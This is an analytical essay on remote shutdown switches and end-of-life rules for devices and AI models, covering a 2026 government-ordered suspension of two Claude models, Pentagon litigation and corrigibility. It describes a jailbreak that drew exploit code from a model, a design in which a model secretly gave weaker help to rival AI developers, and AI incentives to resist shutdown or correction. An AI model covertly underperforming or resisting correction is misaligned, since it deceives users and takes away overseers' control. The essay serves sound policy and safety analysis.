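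Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they doubt their original plan, in which devices would enforce rules automatically and in complete privacy. That plan would require "tremendous trust" that the checks, the update mechanism and the physical protection were all essentially flawless, and they do not think anyone could justify such trust until the technology had been widely used. They would publish the design so that outsiders could examine it, and they expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections.

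Gomes argues that the controls do not have to be perfect, just as door locks are worth having although they do not stop every burglary. That is reasonable for a chip, because someone who defeats its controls gains the use of only that chip. The argument is weaker for a model, because someone who extracts its weights can share them with anyone.

Petrie and colleagues also wanted to avoid chips that force their users to report to an authority or reveal their location. They concluded that the best way to do this would probably be to let users prove how they had used their chips, and to leave out forced updates. A chip without forced updates would have no expiry date, because it would keep working after its updates stopped.

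## The case against a remote switch

Petrie and colleagues' doubts about forced updates point to a broader objection to Geer's rule. Whoever can update or shut down a system has power over everyone who depends on it. Geer warned about attackers who take over the update channel, but the channel's rightful holder can misuse it too, and a government can order the holder to use it.

Geer saw part of this danger. In the keynote, he imagined that smartphones could not be sold without automatic updates. He asked how long it would be before a FISA court, which approves US intelligence surveillance in secret, ordered a special update to one person's phone to gather evidence. Checking the update's signature would not protect the phone's owner, because the signature would be genuine.

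### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. Three days later Anthropic took both offline for everyone.

The US government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government used export-control powers to bar every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that the company's less powerful models stayed online.

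The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic complied with the order but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a narrow finding.

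The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

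Supporters of Geer's rule could count this as a success. Someone found a fault in a model, and its developer withdrew the model, added a safeguard and restored it within three weeks, none of which it could have done with downloaded weights. But Americans lost access too, although the order applied only to foreign nationals. It is also hard to judge whether the fault justified a shutdown, because most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the fault down.

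### Governing the switch or doing without it

In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, argued that the real failure was the lack of rules for turning a model off. He pointed out that the government had published no technical finding and no threshold that the model had crossed. Nobody could contest the order's scope, and there was no independent review. Anthropic said it had seen evidence of only a narrow problem, while the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the company had refused to fix it. The public could not tell who was right.

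Krikorian also thought the shutdown hurt defenders. Firefox's developers had fixed 271 bugs in one release with help from an earlier Mythos model, and more than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless. He conceded that an export control could gain time, but similar abilities were already appearing in other models, including some with open weights. He proposed keeping the switch but governing its use with a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks.

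The security engineer Niels Provos wanted users to avoid a remote switch altogether. "Resilience requires a model no one else can recall," he wrote in *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs* (2026). He argued that a company that builds on a hosted model can lose it through a decision it had no part in. The provider can also raise the price, refuse more requests or replace the model with one that behaves differently. With open weights, a company can keep running the exact version it tested.

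Provos's most troubling example shows that a remote channel can do harm even if its holder never turns anything off. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it disclosed that the model would secretly give less effective help to people developing advanced language models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a backlash, it switched within days to a visible fallback to another model. Provos compared the original design to a compiler (the program that turns source code into software) that produces faulty results for its maker's rivals without warning. A user can see a refusal and go elsewhere, but cannot tell deliberate sabotage from an ordinary mistake. Provos had no evidence that the design had affected his work, but he kept Fable 5 away from any code where it would have mattered.

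Open weights let the owner stop a model from changing, but the owner still cannot read the weights to find out how it will behave. The investor newsletter Silicon Sands News noted that running a model also makes the owner responsible for security, testing and updates.

The more serious difficulty is that if nobody can recall a model, criminals can keep using it too. Provos replied that criminals already have what they need. In his own work, open-weight models had found new software flaws from start to finish, so restricting one hosted model took it away from law-abiding customers without removing the ability to find such flaws. This is a strong argument about hacking tools that already exist, but it does not show that developers should release models with new dangerous abilities in a form nobody can withdraw.

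Granier, in *The Kill Switch Was the Preview*, accepted that the danger was real but wanted governments to regulate the use of models rather than their weights. Hospitals, lenders and companies that make DNA to order would have legal duties, but people who publish weights would not. Open weights would give users an alternative if the holder of a switch abused it. Such duties could work well where a harmful act has to pass through a business that regulators can find. A DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order, but someone who attacks computers from their own machine may not need a supplier like that.

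Sobhan reported that some European politicians called Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to secure its own AI. That would move the switch to Europe, but European users would still depend on whoever held it.

### The Pentagon and its supplier

The US military feared that Anthropic might use a switch. Krikorian noticed an inconsistency between a national security memo from the administration and the June order. The memo said that no company should be able, without federal approval, to disable an AI system that soldiers depend on, but the order did much the same to civilians.

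The dispute began over a contract under which the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from certain contracts. An internal memo warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations.

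The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no basis for this fear in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026). According to the order, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and cannot see what users ask it. Anthropic also cannot update that model like ordinary software, but has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before approving it. The government did not rebut this evidence, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

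Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, thought the court had missed the practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system. Anthropic's control was contractual, since it had no technical means of enforcing its bans. But worry about breaking a contract may also make a commander hesitate.

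On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a parallel case under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for concluding that continued integration of Claude posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, which Bot Mutiny quoted, Anthropic argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that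 favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The California court's findings about access leave open other kinds of influence. A developer shapes a model during training, even if it cannot access the customer's copy afterwards, and the customer still needs the developer for the next version. The customer therefore has to trust the developer even without a remote channel. Unlike most router owners, the Pentagon has some protection because it can test a new version and refuse to install it.

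### Products disabled by their makers

Makers of consumer products have already disabled devices remotely, or removed some of their features, after people bought them. In May 2016 Nest, a sister company of Google, shut down the online service behind Revolv, a hub costing about $300 that controlled lights and other household devices, and the hubs stopped working. In December 2024 Spotify disabled Car Thing, a small screen for playing music in cars that it had sold for about $90, and offered refunds after customers complained. Belkin ended the app and online service for most of its Wemo smart-home devices in January 2026. Owners could still press the buttons on a Wemo plug or light switch, but many lost remote control and schedules.

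The makers ended these products for commercial reasons, not because of a dangerous flaw that nobody could repair. They also chose the dates after people had bought the products. Geer's fixed date would at least be part of the design, so a maker could tell buyers about it and let them decide what a device with a limited life was worth.

Some Wemo devices kept working through Apple's HomeKit, which can control devices over the home network without Belkin's service. This was better for their owners, but it left unsupported devices running on home networks. Geer's rule would have required them to stop working. The owner would lose a working device, while much of the benefit would go to strangers whom a hijacked device might harm, so owners have good reason to resent the rule even where it makes everyone safer.

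### Refusing a command and resisting correction

To guard against misuse of the channel, Geer required that a reachable device be able to refuse a command. Engineers can build this into a router as fixed checks. The router can reject updates that lack a valid signature, refuse to return to an older version with known flaws, or wait for someone to press a physical button before it erases its own software. None of these checks requires the router to judge whether an update is a good idea.

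The software around an AI model can make similar checks before it loads new weights. But a model that can plan and act might also refuse an update for reasons of its own, which AI safety researchers want to prevent. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite a default incentive to resist. A system that pursues a goal has this incentive because it will usually achieve less of that goal after someone turns it off or gives it a different one. Resistance can therefore be part of an effective plan, even for a system with no fear or wish to live.

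"Corrigibility" sets requirements beyond obeying a shutdown command. The system must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, should repair its safety measures or report that they have broken, and must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

The paper shows why this is difficult with the example of a shutdown button. Suppose a system scores its normal work with one formula, U<sub>N</sub>, and switches to another, U<sub>S</sub>, which rewards shutting down, once someone presses the button. If it expects a higher score with the button pressed, it has a reason to get someone to press it. If it expects a lower score, it has a reason to stop them. The designers can add a correction to the score after a press:

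correction = expected U<sub>N</sub> without a press − expected U<sub>S</sub> with a press

The expected value is now the same whether or not the button is pressed, so the system gains nothing by causing or preventing a press. But it also has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into a successor. Soares and colleagues found no formula that met all their requirements.

Geer's duty and corrigibility are compatible as long as the model decides whether to refuse a command by checking only who sent it and whether they followed the agreed procedure. They conflict when an attacker has stolen the developer's credentials, because then only the content of the command could reveal the attack. A model that could refuse a genuine-looking correction because it seemed harmful could also misjudge a legitimate correction and refuse it.

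A partial solution is to treat commands differently according to what an attacker could do with them. A model could decline a harmful task but never resist being turned off, since users would lose the service if an attacker shut it down, but the model would not act against them. An attacker who could retrain the model could do more harm. People and software outside the model should authorise retraining, so that the model's judgment can't block a correction.

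### Abandoned code and retired models

Another proposal in Geer's keynote works against a fixed end of life. He noted that people who abandon a car or a bank account eventually lose their claim to it, and thought software should work the same way. A company that abandoned a program would have to make its source code public, which he called "the worst option, except for all the others". Apple and Microsoft had by then stopped updating older systems that many people still used, and Geer expected volunteers or other companies would be willing to write the security patches.

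For devices, the two proposals can work together. A router could be set to stop working on a fixed date after its maker left the market, unless someone used the published code to take over maintaining it. With the code, owners of Revolv hubs might have been able to run a replacement for the service that Nest shut down.

When a provider withdraws a hosted AI model and no copies exist elsewhere, the model has ended in the way Geer's rule requires. Publishing its weights would bring it back as copies that nobody can update remotely and that never expire. It would also do less for security than publishing source code, because outsiders could fine-tune the model, but Zingg and colleagues found that fine-tuning often fails to remove a flaw.

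Publishing a retired model would let former users keep a model their work depends on, and an old model adds less danger once better ones are freely available. But a provider may retire a model because it is expensive to run, even though it is still capable enough to be misused, so age alone is a poor test of whether publication is safe.

As a smaller first step for anyone who found his proposal too drastic, Geer asked what should happen when a company that issues the internet's security certificates goes bankrupt: "Who gets the keys?" For AI, a trusted archive could hold a retired model's weights and run the model for researchers and former customers without giving out copies, which would leave the archive in control of the switch.

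### Ways to limit the switch

Krikorian's rules would make a shutdown harder to abuse, and Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. The company has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks, which could help set a threshold. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to find. By Anthropic's account, the June finding would have scored low on the first criterion. But a government could hardly rely on a scale written by the companies it was supposed to restrain.

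Some faults will be too dangerous to leave in place during review. A government could order a shutdown first, with the order lapsing after a few days unless an independent body confirmed it. This would apply Geer's fixed end of life to the order.

Dividing control among several people or organisations would reduce the danger from any one of them. Suppose that each of three key holders has a 10% chance of approving a bad command and a 10% chance of rejecting a good one. If approval requires any two of them, the chance of each error falls to 2.8%. If it requires all three, they will approve a bad command only 0.1% of the time but block a good one 27.1% of the time.

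These figures assume that the holders make mistakes independently. A government with legal power over all three could order them all to approve, so at least some would have to be in other countries. Even then, divided keys would protect chips and downloaded software better than hosted models, because a provider can always turn off its own computers.

An end date fixed in advance needs no remote command, so nobody can bring it forward to punish a customer or win a dispute. But it can't help with a serious fault discovered the day after release, and it ends good systems along with bad ones. A renewable licence lets good systems keep running, but whoever renews it can still shut a system down, though more slowly, by refusing renewal. With a three-month licence, users would have up to three months after a refusal to challenge it in court or move to another system.
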